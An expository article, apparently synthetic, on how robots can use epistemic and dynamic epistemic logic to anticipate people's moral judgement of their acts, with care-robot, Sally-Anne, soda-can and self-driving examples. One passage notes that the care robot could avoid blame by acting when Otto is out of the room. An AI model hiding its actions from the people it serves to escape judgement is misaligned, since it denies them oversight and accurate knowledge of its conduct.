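# How a robot can use epistemic logic to anticipate the moral judgement of its actions

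## The problem and the logic it needs

Epistemic logic deals with what agents know, and doxastic logic deals with what they believe. Both add a few symbols to ordinary logic, so a sentence like "Nora knows that the medicine is unsafe" can be written as a formula with exact truth conditions, which a machine can check. Philosophers worked out the basic ideas in the 1950s and 1960s. Computer scientists and economists later applied them, mostly to settings where several parties act on what they think the others know.

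Robots that work among people are in such a setting. People explain and predict each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. In the false-belief task, a well-known test of this ability, the test-taker must attribute to another person a belief that the test-taker knows is false. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces the idea from research on primates in 1978 and on children in 1983 to Scassellati's 2002 paper on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot. By 2018, the journal *Science Robotics* had listed the ability among the grand challenges of robotics. In *Robot Theory of Mind from Modal Logic*, Pease describes a reasoning system that takes other agents' knowledge and goals into account when it plans.

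Anticipating moral judgement is a narrower use of the same ability. A robot that can work out what an onlooker will believe about its action can also work out, before it acts, whether the onlooker will blame it.

### A recalled medicine

Suppose a care robot looks after Otto, who takes a medicine every day. The manufacturer recalls the medicine as unsafe. The robot receives the notice and takes the packet out of Otto's cabinet while he watches. Otto has not heard about the recall and thinks the medicine is safe. His nurse, Nora, has read the notice, but she was out of the house when the robot took the packet, so she does not know whether the medicine has been removed.

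Whether the robot acted rightly is fairly easy to decide here. Ethical theory alone is not enough to predict what Otto will think, because that depends on what he has seen and heard. A *judge* is anyone whose moral view of the action the robot is trying to predict, and a *verdict* is the judge's approval or disapproval. Otto and Nora are both judges, with different information.

The usual way to represent such differences is a possible-worlds model. It consists of a set of worlds (ways things might be), the basic facts that hold in each, and an accessibility relation for each agent. The relation links each world to every world the agent cannot rule out there. Two facts matter in Otto's case: whether the robot removed the medicine and whether the medicine is good. Together they give four possible worlds.

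| World | Removed? | Good? | Robot considers possible | Otto considers possible | Nora considers possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 (actual) | yes | no | w1 | w3 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | no | no | w2 | w4 | w1, w2 |
| w3 | yes | yes | w3 | w3 | w3, w4 |
| w4 | no | yes | w4 | w4 | w3, w4 |

In the actual world, w1, the robot knows all the facts and considers only w1 possible. Nora cannot tell w1 from w2. Otto considers only w3 possible, where the medicine is good, even though he is in w1.

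An agent knows (or believes) a statement in a given world if the statement is true in every world that the agent considers possible there. K_Nora means "Nora knows that", B_Otto means "Otto believes that" and ¬ means "not". In both worlds that Nora considers possible, the medicine is not good, so K_Nora ¬good is true in w1. The removal happened in only one of them, so she does not know whether it happened. B_Otto good is also true in w1, although the medicine is not good there.

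This way of thinking goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) extended work that G. H. von Wright had published in 1951. Its central idea, as simplified in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), is that any attitude such as knowing or believing divides the possible worlds into those that fit it and those that do not. Hintikka came to prefer the word "scenarios", and called talk of possible worlds a symptom of "intellectual megalomania", a remark repeated in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*. His word is probably better for a robot, since the four "worlds" above describe only one cabinet.

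### Rules for knowledge and for belief

Logicians most often describe knowledge with a system called S5. For any agent a and any statements φ and ψ, its axioms are:

- **K:** K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ). An agent who knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, also knows ψ.
- **T:** K_a φ → φ. Whatever an agent knows is true.
- **4:** K_a φ → K_a K_a φ. An agent who knows something knows that it knows it.
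- **5:** ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. An agent who does not know something knows that it does not.

The letter K names both an axiom and the knowledge operator. Axioms T, 4 and 5 each correspond to a property of the accessibility relation. T, for instance, requires every world to be accessible from itself. Together, the three axioms make the relation divide the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. In Nora's column, w1 and w2 form one group, and w3 and w4 form another. Axiom 5 also holds for her, as she does not know whether the packet is still in the cabinet, and she knows that she does not.

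Otto's false belief violates axiom T. The usual system for belief, KD45, therefore replaces K with B throughout and T with a weaker axiom, D: B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ. Under D, no agent believes both a statement and its negation. In terms of worlds, D requires only that an agent always consider some world possible, which need not be the actual one. KD45 can therefore represent Otto's beliefs, which are consistent even though one is false.

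All these axioms are idealisations. In *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) describe a pupil who can answer a question only after asking a few more questions. The pupil apparently knew the answer without knowing that he knew it, which contradicts axiom 4. They consider axiom 5 the most debatable, and Hintikka rejected it.

Using K and B together also takes some care. If we add the principle that an agent believes whatever it knows, the combined system cannot describe a person who wrongly thinks he knows something, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak (1993). Suppose Otto believes that he *knows* the medicine is good, as people who are sure of something generally do. He does not know it, since it is false. By axiom 5 he then knows that he does not know it, and by the added principle he believes that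 he does not know it. He therefore believes both that he knows it and that he does not, which D forbids. Anyone who models Otto has to give up one of the principles or describe him with B alone. B alone is usually enough for predicting verdicts, since Otto's reaction depends on what he believes, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A formula such as B_Otto good is itself a statement, so it can go inside another operator. B_robot B_Otto good means "the robot believes that Otto believes that the medicine is good". The table is enough to check this nested belief. In w1, the robot considers only w1 possible. From w1, Otto considers only w3 possible, and the medicine is good in w3, so the formula is true in w1.

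Otto also has beliefs about the robot. From w1 his column leads to w3, and in w3 the robot's column leads back to w3, where the medicine is good. So B_Otto B_robot good is true in w1, which means Otto believes that the robot believes the medicine is good, although the robot knows it is not. This is the *attributed belief*, meaning what the judge takes the robot to have believed when it acted. The robot can compute it, because B_robot B_Otto B_robot good is also true in w1.

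Otto's opinion of the medicine does not determine what he thinks the robot believes about it, so the robot needs to track both to anticipate his verdict. We can add a fifth world in which the medicine is good but a false notice has led the robot to believe it is not, and have Otto's column lead there instead. Otto still thinks the medicine is good, but he now attributes the removal to an honest error, so his verdict is likely to be milder.

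The robot sometimes needs distinct worlds that agree on every basic fact. Suppose the robot leaves Otto a note about the recall and cannot tell whether he has read it. It needs two worlds in which it has removed an unsafe medicine, one where Otto has learned of the recall and one where he has not. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues work through a similar case, in which Bob, late for a job interview, asks a friend to warn the interviewer and cannot tell whether the warning got through. No fixed, finite number of worlds is enough to represent every pattern of nested knowledge.

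Nesting knowledge without end gives *common knowledge*, where everyone in a group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a model, φ is common knowledge in a group if it is true in every world reachable by following the members' links, in any order and for any number of steps. Starting from w1, the links of the robot and Nora lead only to w1 and w2, so it is common knowledge between them that the medicine is not good. The links of the robot and Otto lead only to w1 and w3, so they share a common belief (defined the same way, with belief in place of knowledge) that the robot removed the medicine. Neither fact is common knowledge or common belief among all three.

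Written messages are poor at producing common knowledge. In another example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann e-mails Bob about a dinner. Bob reads the message, but Ann does not know that he has. He replies, but does not know whether she has read the reply. Each further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same uncertainty, whereas a phone call produces common knowledge at once. By the same reasoning, a robot that explains the recall to Otto aloud comes closer to common knowledge than one that leaves a note.

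### What a predicted verdict consists of

With nested belief available, a prediction of blame can take a definite form. The robot believes that the judge believes that:

1. the robot did the act;
2. the robot believed that harm would follow;
3. the robot could have done otherwise;
4. the act breaks a standard that the judge holds.

This can be written as B_robot B_judge (did ∧ B_robot harm ∧ otherwise ∧ breach), where ∧ means "and". The schema is an aid to explanation, not a theory of blame. For example, it treats blame as all or nothing, whereas formal measures of blameworthiness allow degrees.

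The schema stays close to what philosophers say about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) separates a control condition (whether the agent acted freely) from an epistemic one (whether the agent was aware of what it was doing). In its main example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Whether John deserves blame seems to depend on his awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to him. The schema differs mainly in making everything depend on the judge's point of view. The robot need not have believed that harm would follow, so long as the judge thinks it believed this, and the standard in condition (4) is the judge's own.

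Condition (2) requires belief rather than knowledge, and a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen supports this choice. Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He correctly believes that the powder is arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because the chemist's reputation means he isn't justified in being confident. He still seems exactly as blameworthy as he would be if he knew.

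Other parts of the schema are more open to dispute. Sartorio argues that an agent can deserve blame even while believing that she could not have done otherwise, as long as the belief did not interfere with her deliberation. This is a reason not to require awareness of alternatives, and it casts some doubt on condition (3). Condition (2) is also too strict in one respect. If John thought the button was a light switch because he ignored a warning sign above it, many philosophers would hold him responsible for his ignorance and so for the fall. A judge might likewise blame a robot for failing to check a notice, even without thinking that it foresaw any harm.

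To apply the schema to Otto and Nora, we assume that the removal harms Otto only if the medicine is good. We also assume that both of them think a carer should not take away a patient's medicine without explaining why, and that both think the robot could have left the packet where it was. Otto then believes that all four conditions hold. He saw the robot remove the packet, and in the only world he considers possible, the robot knows that it is taking good medicine from a man who needs it. The robot should therefore expect Otto to disapprove, even though condition (2) is in fact false.

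Nora's verdict fails earlier, at condition (1), because she does not believe that the robot has done anything yet. Suppose that Otto complains to her, and she now accepts that the robot removed the medicine, could have left it, and should have explained itself. She still differs from Otto on condition (2), because she believes that the robot knew about the recall. She may think that it owed him an explanation, but not that it knowingly harmed him.

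This also indicates that the robot would have to tell Otto it knew of the recall when it acted. If Otto learned only of the recall, he might conclude that the robot took a medicine it believed to be good and was just lucky.

### Briggs's soda cans

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs argues that a robot needs this modelling even if its ethical rules are good. The paper supposes that the robot already has a perfect ethical reasoner, a black box that returns the right answer to any well-posed moral problem. The robot must still turn what it perceives and hears into input for the box, and a wrong input can produce a wrong act.

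To isolate the difficulty, Briggs reduces ethics to one rule, that the robot must not knock down a soda-can tower that does not belong to its operator. The robot stands in a room with several coloured towers, and the red one belongs to someone who is absent. The first design, M1, refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because its designers did not program it to infer that moving forward would do so. They can add that inference, and then others for hidden towers and for towers that fall against their neighbours, but the list has no obvious end, and a robot that checked every item might never get anything done.

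The later designs fail because of what they believe about the operator. GI-1 (for "gullible idiot") has the missing inference but believes everything it is told, so the operator can fool it by saying that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. GI-2 trusts its own sensors over testimony, but it knocks the tower down when the operator says that the owner has since given it to him. GI/PS-1, half gullible idiot and half "paranoid skeptic", stops believing the operator as soon as he orders something unethical. The trickster gives up, but ordinary users find the robot useless because it also disbelieves someone who simply forgot which tower was which and tries to explain the mistake.

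These robots have no way to tell malice from error. According to Briggs, the robot would have to establish that the operator knows the rule, realises his command will bring down the forbidden tower, and wants it carried out anyway. It could try asking him. If told to go straight, it could object that this would knock over the red tower, and an honest operator would apologise. Briggs admits that this does not fully solve the problem, since the robot would be judging the operator's honesty by his own statements. The case is a thought experiment, so it shows how a perfect rule can go wrong, but not how often it would. That seems enough to reject the idea that ethical rules alone are sufficient.

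Briggs's robot judges its operator, whereas Otto's care robot tries to predict how other people will judge it. Both cases involve similar elements (a rule, foreseen damage and a choice to go ahead), but the care robot has to reason about one more level of belief. Briggs's robot needs beliefs about what the operator believes, whereas the care robot needs beliefs about what Otto believes that *it* believed. Asking also helps the care robot less, because a question about the medicine would change what Otto believes. To anticipate his verdict, the robot must work out what he will believe after an event that has not happened yet. The table above describes a single moment, so it has no rule for that. Dynamic epistemic logic supplies one, and Dissing and Bolander (2020) implemented it on a humanoid robot in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*.

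## How beliefs change when an action is seen or missed

Otto cannot blame the robot for an act he knows nothing about. Condition (1) of the schema, that the judge believes the robot did the act, therefore depends mostly on who was watching. Dynamic epistemic logic treats an action as an operation that turns a possible-worlds model of what everyone believes before the action into a model of what they believe afterwards. A robot can compute the second model without performing the action, so it can work out in advance what Otto and Nora would believe.

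### Two copies of every world

Dissing and Bolander gave their robot a simplified version of the logic. Each world contains ordinary facts, such as "the red cube is in box 1", and *observability atoms*, such as "Sally sees Anne", which means that Sally is looking at Anne and so observes everything Anne does. All agents see themselves. An action consists of the agent who performs it and a list of facts that become true or false. When Anne moves a marble from a basket to a box, "the marble is in the basket" becomes false and "the marble is in the box" becomes true. Leaving a room is also an action. If Sally leaves, "Sally sees Anne" and "Anne sees Sally" both become false.

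Agents observe an action if they see whoever performs it, or if the action changes whom they see. The new model then takes five steps to build:

1. Make two copies of every world. In the *old copy*, leave the facts alone. In the *updated copy*, make the changes on the action's list.
2. Treat the updated copy of the actual world as the new actual world.
3. Take each link that an agent had from a world w to a world v. If the agent observes the action, draw a link from the updated copy of w to the updated copy of v. If not, draw it from the updated copy of w to the *old* copy of v.
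4. Within the old copy, keep all the links as they were.
5. Drop every world that no chain of links from the actual world can reach, since it has no effect on what anyone believes.

The old copy is the world as it looks to people who missed the action. They think nothing has happened and that everyone else thinks so too.

### The Sally-Anne task, state by state

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally believes the marble is, and most children over four correctly answer that it is the basket. In the robot's version, two people stand behind a table, a red cube replaces the marble, and boxes 1 and 2 replace the basket and the box.

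| State | What has just happened | Worlds | Sally believes the cube is in | Anne believes the cube is in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | Both are in the room | 1 | neither box | neither box |
| s1 | Sally puts the cube in box 1 | 1 | box 1 | box 1 |
| s2 | Sally leaves | 1 | box 1 | box 1 |
| s3 | Anne takes the cube out of box 1 | 2 | box 1 | neither box |
| s4 | Anne puts the cube in box 2 | 2 | box 1 | box 2 |

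Up to s2, both women observe every action, so no link leads into the old copy and we can drop it. When Anne takes the cube out, Sally no longer sees her, so we keep both copies. Anne's link leads from the actual world back to itself, while Sally's leads to the old copy, where the cube is still in box 1. Anne's next action turns the two worlds into four, but only two are reachable, one with the cube in box 2 and one with it in box 1. To answer the test question, the robot looks for a box x that makes "Sally believes that the cube is in x" true, and finds box 1.

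Who observes an action depends on the situation in which it happens, so the observability atoms record this information in the worlds. Bolander (2018), in *Seeing is Believing*, first formalised the task without these atoms, by describing Anne's move as an action that only Anne observes. This gives the right answer for the usual story. But if Sally never leaves the room, the same action still gives her a false belief about a marble that moved in front of her.

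Bolander also explains why a robot must not assume that other people share its beliefs. We can write this assumption as B_a φ → B_a B_b φ, which means that if a believes φ, then a believes that b believes φ too. If the care robot reasoned like this and believed that the medicine is unsafe, it would have to believe that Otto thinks so too. It could not attribute a false belief to him without contradicting itself.

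### Right about the cube, wrong about each other

Dissing and Bolander also devised a harder task with three people, here called Alice, Ben and Clara. They start in the same room, with the cube in box 1. Alice leaves. Ben moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. Clara moves it back to box 1. Alice then returns, moves the cube to box 2, and leaves again.

Alice and Ben now both believe that the cube is in box 2, and both are right, since each of them put it there. But Alice did not see Ben move it, and she knows that he did not see her move it, so she thinks he still believes it is in box 1. Ben makes the same mistake about her. Applying the update to each action in turn leaves four worlds:

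| World | Cube is in | Alice considers possible | Ben considers possible | Clara considers possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 (actual) | box 2 | v2 | v3 | v1 |
| v2 | box 2 | v2 | v4 | v2 |
| v3 | box 2 | v4 | v3 | v3 |
| v4 | box 1 | v4 | v4 | v4 |

In v4, nobody has moved the cube. In v2, only Alice has moved it, and in v3, only Ben has. Alice's link leads from v1 to v2, and Ben's link leads from v2 to v4, where the cube is in box 1. So Alice believes that Ben believes the cube is in box 1.

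Otto would make the same kind of mistake if he learned of the recall but not that the robot had known about it.

The five steps give an agent no way to discover a mistake. This causes no problem in the story because Clara puts the cube back, so Alice finds it where she expects it. But suppose Clara had left it in box 2, and Alice had come back and moved it from there to box 3. In the world Alice considers possible, the cube is in box 1. The update would delete "the cube is in box 2", which is already false in that world, and add "the cube is in box 3". Alice would then believe that the cube is in both box 1 and box 3.

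The simplified rule also assumes that nobody watches in secret. It takes the list of observers from the actual world and uses it in every other world. Bolander's fuller logic checks the observability atoms in each world separately, which matters in the chocolate task. John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. He then peeks through the window and sees Mary, who has not noticed him, move the bar to a box. "John sees Mary" is true in the actual world but false in the world that Mary considers possible. In the fuller logic, John therefore believes that the bar is in the box, and Mary believes that he believes it is in the drawer. Under the simplified rule, John would count as an observer in Mary's world too, so the rule would wrongly imply that Mary thinks he knows where the bar is. A robot that thinks it is alone may be in Mary's position, and it will then overlook someone who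 is going to judge it.

### The experiment with Pepper

Dissing and Bolander tested their system on Pepper, a humanoid robot made by Softbank Robotics. Of two external cameras beside the robot, one covered the table and the other covered the people behind the table. The cubes and boxes carried printed markers, and neural networks recognised faces and body poses. The system used simple geometric rules to identify actions from this data. If a person's hand entered a small sphere around a cube, the system recorded that the person had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared into the opening of a box, the system recorded that the person had put it there.

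Fifty people who were unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs, in different places and under different lighting. The robot identified the false beliefs correctly in all 25. In most of the runs, it missed at least one action and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat it, usually because someone had moved a cube too fast, which blurred the image and hid the marker. The software was easily fast enough, updating its model and answering 50 times a second.

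The perfect score is mainly evidence about the logic and the software that implements it. It is not very surprising, because the update yields the right beliefs by construction if the list of actions is right. The repeats kept perception errors from affecting the score. Dissing and Bolander give no score without the repeats, but it would presumably be a lot lower. A care robot gets no repeats, since Otto will not walk past the door again if the robot fails to notice him the first time.

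The three-person task is better evidence that the method is general. Dissing and Bolander designed it on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, which answered correctly without any new programming. The method should also handle any other story in which people move cubes and enter or leave the room.

The model assumes that everyone in the room sees everyone else, so a participant staring at a phone would still count as an observer. It also assumes that everyone knows who has entered or left, and that the robot is never wrong about the facts. These assumptions mattered little in the experiment, because the participants were acting out a story at a table. In a home, people are often present without paying attention, so to predict blame, the robot has to know whether Otto noticed what it did.

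### The medicine again

The care robot can apply the same update before it touches Otto's packet. At that point, only w2 and w4 from the earlier table matter. The packet is in the cabinet in both. The medicine is unsafe in w2, which is the actual world, and good in w4. The robot and Nora know that it is unsafe. Otto's link leads from w2 to w4 because he thinks the medicine is good.

The robot works out what would happen if it removed the packet while Otto watched and Nora was out. World w1 is the updated copy of w2, and w3 is the updated copy of w4. The actual world would become w1. Otto is an observer, so his link from w2 to w4 would become a link from w1 to w3. He would believe that the robot had taken good medicine, and condition (1) would hold. Nora is not an observer, so her link would lead from w1 to w2, and she would believe that the packet was still in the cabinet.

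This matches the earlier table for Otto but not for Nora, who cannot tell w1 from w2 in that table. The simplified rule cannot produce such doubt, since it makes anyone who misses an action certain that nothing happened. That certainty is reasonable for Sally, who has no particular reason to suspect Anne, but much less reasonable for a nurse who has read the recall notice and may expect somebody to act on it.

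The general form of dynamic epistemic logic, which Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998, can represent Nora properly. It replaces the two copies with an *event model*, which is a set of events that may have occurred, each with a precondition and effects. For each agent, links run from each event to the events that the agent cannot rule out when it occurs. The new model has a world for each pair of an old world and an event whose precondition holds there. An agent has a link between two pairs if it has one between their old worlds and one between their events. Logicians call this operation the *product update*.

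This example needs only two events, one where the robot removes the packet and one where nothing happens. The robot and Otto can tell these events apart, but Nora cannot. Combining the two events with w2 and w4 gives four pairs, which are exactly w1 to w4. The links between them match the earlier table, including Nora's doubt.

Condition (1) fails for Nora in either version, so the robot should expect no blame from her yet. The versions differ once Otto complains to her. If she was only unsure whether the packet was still in the cabinet, she can discard w2. If she was certain it was there, she has to give up a belief, which is harder to model than it sounds.

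The calculation also implies, less comfortably, that the robot could avoid the predicted blame, at least until Otto opened the cabinet, by waiting for him to leave the room. His link would then lead from w1 to w4, and he would believe that his medicine was still in the cabinet. Searching for actions with effects like this is a form of epistemic planning.

### When Otto hears about the recall

Suppose Nora tells Otto that the manufacturer has recalled the medicine. The standard model of a truthful announcement deletes every world in which the announcement is false. In w1, Otto considers only w3 possible, and in w3 the medicine is good. The announcement deletes w3, so Otto then considers no world possible.

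Otto now has no worlds left that he considers possible, so he counts as believing every statement, including both that the medicine is safe and that it is unsafe. Bolander points out that Sally would have the same problem if Anne told her where the marble was. The tasks he formalises avoid it because nobody in them announces anything. A robot predicting verdicts can't avoid it so easily, because the obvious response to unfair blame is to explain, and an explanation is an announcement.

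Both papers recommend *plausibility models*, developed by Baltag and Smets, to fix this problem. Each agent ranks worlds by how likely it finds them. It believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds, but keeps the less plausible ones in the ranking. When new information rules out the most plausible worlds, the agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible of those that remain. If the source is not fully reliable, the information can move worlds down the ranking without removing them.

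Otto's ranking after the removal might look like this. We need one new world, w6, in which the medicine is unsafe but the robot took it without having read the notice. (The fifth world was the earlier one with the false notice.)

| Otto's ranking | World | Is the medicine good? | Had the robot read about the recall? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| most plausible | w3 | yes | no |
| next | w6 | no | no |
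| least plausible | w1 (actual) | no | yes |

At first, Otto believes what is true in w3. Nora's news eliminates w3 and leaves w6 as the most plausible world. He now believes, correctly, that the medicine is unsafe, but he also thinks the robot believed it was good when it took it. From his point of view, condition (2) still holds, so he still has reason to blame the robot. If the robot then tells him that it had read the notice before it took the packet, this eliminates w6 too. Only w1 remains and condition (2) fails, though he may still resent that nobody asked him.

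If Otto had ranked w1 above w6, Nora's news alone would have been enough for him to clear the robot of knowingly causing harm. The prediction depends on this ranking, which the logic does not provide. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* proposes counting abnormalities, so that a world with fewer of them is more plausible. If a recall counts as one abnormality and a carer taking away medicine it thinks is good counts as another, then w1 has one and w6 has two, and Otto would clear the robot as soon as he heard about the recall.

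But w3 also has one abnormality, the same number as w1. By this count, Otto should have begun to doubt his medicine as soon as he saw the robot take it, and some patients probably would. Bolander similarly remarks that Sally might suspect Anne had moved the marble if she knew that Anne wanted it. The standard task leaves out such reasoning about motives. A robot that predicts blame probably can't leave it out, because people who see the robot do something odd will wonder why.

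### Proving what Sally believes

The methods above build a model and check what each agent believes in it. In *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) derive agents' beliefs by proof instead. They combine epistemic logic with the *event calculus*, a formalism for reasoning about when events happen and what they change. Their system has statements about what agents see, believe and know, and inference rules that Arkoudas and Bringsjord consider psychologically plausible. They implemented it as an interactive theorem prover, in which a user can derive Sally's false belief from the events of the story.

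According to *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks* (Braüner, 2014), one attraction of this approach is that Arkoudas and Bringsjord tailored their rules to avoid logical omniscience, the assumption that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Possible-worlds models have this assumption built in.

A proof also has to spell out steps that the two-copy update performs automatically. According to Braüner, the Sally-Anne task presupposes a principle of inertia, by which people keep a belief over time unless they come to believe something contrary. Sally therefore still believes that the marble is in the basket. The two-copy update needs no separate principle because the old copy preserves her belief. Braüner also finds that the rules used by Arkoudas and Bringsjord do not explicitly represent the shift to Sally's perspective. His own system uses hybrid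 logic, which has names for particular points of view, so a proof can show where the reasoner adopts Sally's perspective and where it leaves it.

Proofs can handle deeply nested beliefs as well, so depth is not a reason to prefer models. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) report in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* that their automated prover, ShadowProver, can simulate false-belief tasks at any level. At level three, for example, one person secretly watches another who is secretly watching. For a robot that expects blame, the main advantage of a proof is probably that it can also serve as an explanation, with each line a step from "Otto was in the room" to "Otto thinks I took good medicine". But the robot has to find a new proof for each question, whereas once it has a model, it can answer a question about anyone's beliefs by following a few links.

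### One belief base per person

Earlier robots used a simpler method than either of these. Breazeal and colleagues in 2009, and Milliez and colleagues in 2014, built robots that kept a separate belief base for each person. When something happened, the robot updated a person's belief base only if it estimated that the person could see the event. This was enough to pass the Sally-Anne task.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, apply the same idea to a whole household. Their robot keeps one map of where objects are and another that estimates where a person believes those objects are. To determine what the person can see, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, and checks whether a wall blocks their view of each object. If the person goes out of sight, the robot estimates their likely route and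 which objects were visible along it.

Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated home, in a scenario called "Parents are Out!". Someone returns to find most of the household's objects in new places and walks through the rooms while the robot follows. In a preliminary run in which nothing had moved, the maps were off by less than 0.25 metres per object with the robot's own perception, and less than 0.15 metres with perfect perception. They attributed these errors to the simulator. They also ran the system on a real robot, a Stretch RE2, without changing the core code or models, though the hardware limited it substantially. This work addresses the weakest part of the Pepper experiment, finding out what a person has seen.

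Other recent systems differ mostly in what they do with the beliefs they infer. Pepper could already tell people where a cube was if they came to fetch it with a false belief about its location, and it stayed silent if they were right. The simulated robot in *MindHelper* (2026) ignores a false belief until it interferes with a task. When David cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This is sensible for a helper but would not suit the care robot, because Otto's false belief about the medicine may not interfere with any task and is still the reason he blames the robot.

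Some researchers use nested beliefs to coordinate teams of robots. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) combines dynamic epistemic logic with reasoning about what teammates believe. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), each robot records which teammates it believes have discovered a task and uses this record to predict what they will do. Teammates with known software are presumably easier to predict than Otto. The simulator *BeliefNest* (2025) lets embodied agents infer one another's beliefs in false-belief tasks, and *DEL-ToM* (2025) applies the product update to stories given to language models.

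*The Observer–Situation Lattice* (Alqithami, 2026) argues that nested models take too much computation for real-time use and proposes a flat structure. Each belief belongs to a pair of an observer and a situation, and better-informed observers inherit the beliefs of less-informed ones. Inheritance saves work when the less-informed observer is right. But if Otto ranked below the robot, his mistaken belief that the medicine is good would count as evidence for the robot too. A designer would have to leave the two unranked or rely on the system's separate procedure for isolating contradictions.

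For condition (1), one belief base per person may well be enough, since the robot only needs to know whether Otto believes it took the packet. Condition (2) concerns what Otto believes the robot believed, so the robot would need a belief base for itself inside Otto's. Designers could nest the bases to any fixed depth, but the earlier robots that Dissing and Bolander surveyed all had only one level.

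## What the robot knew: permissible choice and degrees of blame

Once Otto believes that the robot took his medicine, his verdict depends mostly on what he thinks the robot believed and what else he thinks it could have done, which are conditions (2) and (3) of the schema. The robot's knowledge and alternatives also matter before anyone judges it, because it has to choose between its options using what it knows.

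### Choosing without seeing the side road

The *situation calculus* is a logical language for describing actions and their effects. A *situation* is a history of the actions performed so far, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A *fluent* is a fact that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether a robot is holding a certain block.

Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*, use Scherl and Levesque's extension of this language, which represents knowledge with a fluent, K(s′, s). It means that an agent in situation s thinks it might be in s′. K is the same accessibility relation as before, but it relates situations instead of worlds. An ordinary action moves every accessible situation forward by one step. A *sensing action* also eliminates the situations in which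 the sensor would have given a different reading, so the agent can choose to learn something before committing to a course of action.

In the main example from Pagnucco and colleagues, an autonomous car sees a pedestrian ahead and cannot stop in time. It can go straight, which will kill the pedestrian, or swerve into a side fork on the left. Two more pedestrians are crossing the fork, but the car does not know this. It can also sense left before it decides. We can represent its ignorance with two initial situations that it cannot tell apart, and count the deaths in each (assuming that sensing takes no time):

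| Plan | Deaths if the fork is empty | Deaths if two people are on it (actual) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve left | 0 | 2 |
| Sense left, then choose | 0 | 1 |

Sensing first is at least as good as either alternative in both situations, so the car does not need probabilities to prefer it. If the car assigns a 10% chance to people being on the fork, sensing first also has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.1, compared with 0.2 for swerving and 1 for going straight.

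A rule that counted only the deaths the car *knows* will follow would count one death for going straight and none for swerving, so the car's ignorance would make the most dangerous option look the safest.

Pagnucco and colleagues make two consequentialist proposals for judging actions by their known or expected consequences. In both, the designer specifies a goal and a function that rates how good an outcome is. The first proposal compares only final outcomes. An acceptable plan must be executable, reach the goal and end in an outcome morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The second considers all the sequences of actions that lead to the goal. In both, the comparison has to cover every situation the car cannot rule out. If it covered only the actual situation, sensing would look like wasted effort, because sensing and then going straight causes the same death as going straight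 at once.

They also add duties. An agent must follow the duties it knows it has, and these take priority over comparing outcomes. A car that knew it had a duty to look before leaving its lane would therefore sense left even if it were almost sure that the fork was empty. Pagnucco and colleagues apply the approach to driving and to social robots, and outline an implementation in answer set programming, in which a solver searches for plans that satisfy a set of logical rules.

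Now suppose the car swerves without looking, and a bystander on the corner can see all three pedestrians. To her, the car killed two people when it could have killed one. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a utilitarian principle that matches her verdict on the choice. It permits a plan only if the resulting state is at least as good as that of any other available plan. The principle rates plans by what actually results from a given starting point, so the car's ignorance does not make its choice permissible.

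Her judgement of the *car* depends on what she thinks it saw. If she assumes it saw what she did, she will conclude that it knowingly killed two people to spare one. If she realises it could not see down the fork, she may still blame it for not looking, which is a different and probably less serious charge.

Even sensing first might not protect the car from blame. If it looked left and then went straight, a bystander would see only a car driving into a pedestrian. *Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) uses a version of the situation calculus in which all actions are assumed to be observable, even if their effects are not. But a bystander cannot see a car consult a sensor, so the car would have to tell her that it had looked.

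### From cause to blame

A rule of permissible choice classifies plans as acceptable or unacceptable. But blame comes in degrees, and people assign it for particular outcomes. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) build a measure of blame from a theory of causation.

They describe a case with *structural equations*, which specify how each variable depends on the others. To find out what would have happened if an event had gone differently, we set its variable to another value and solve the equations again. Under the simplest test of causation, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. But if a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after certain changes to the other votes.

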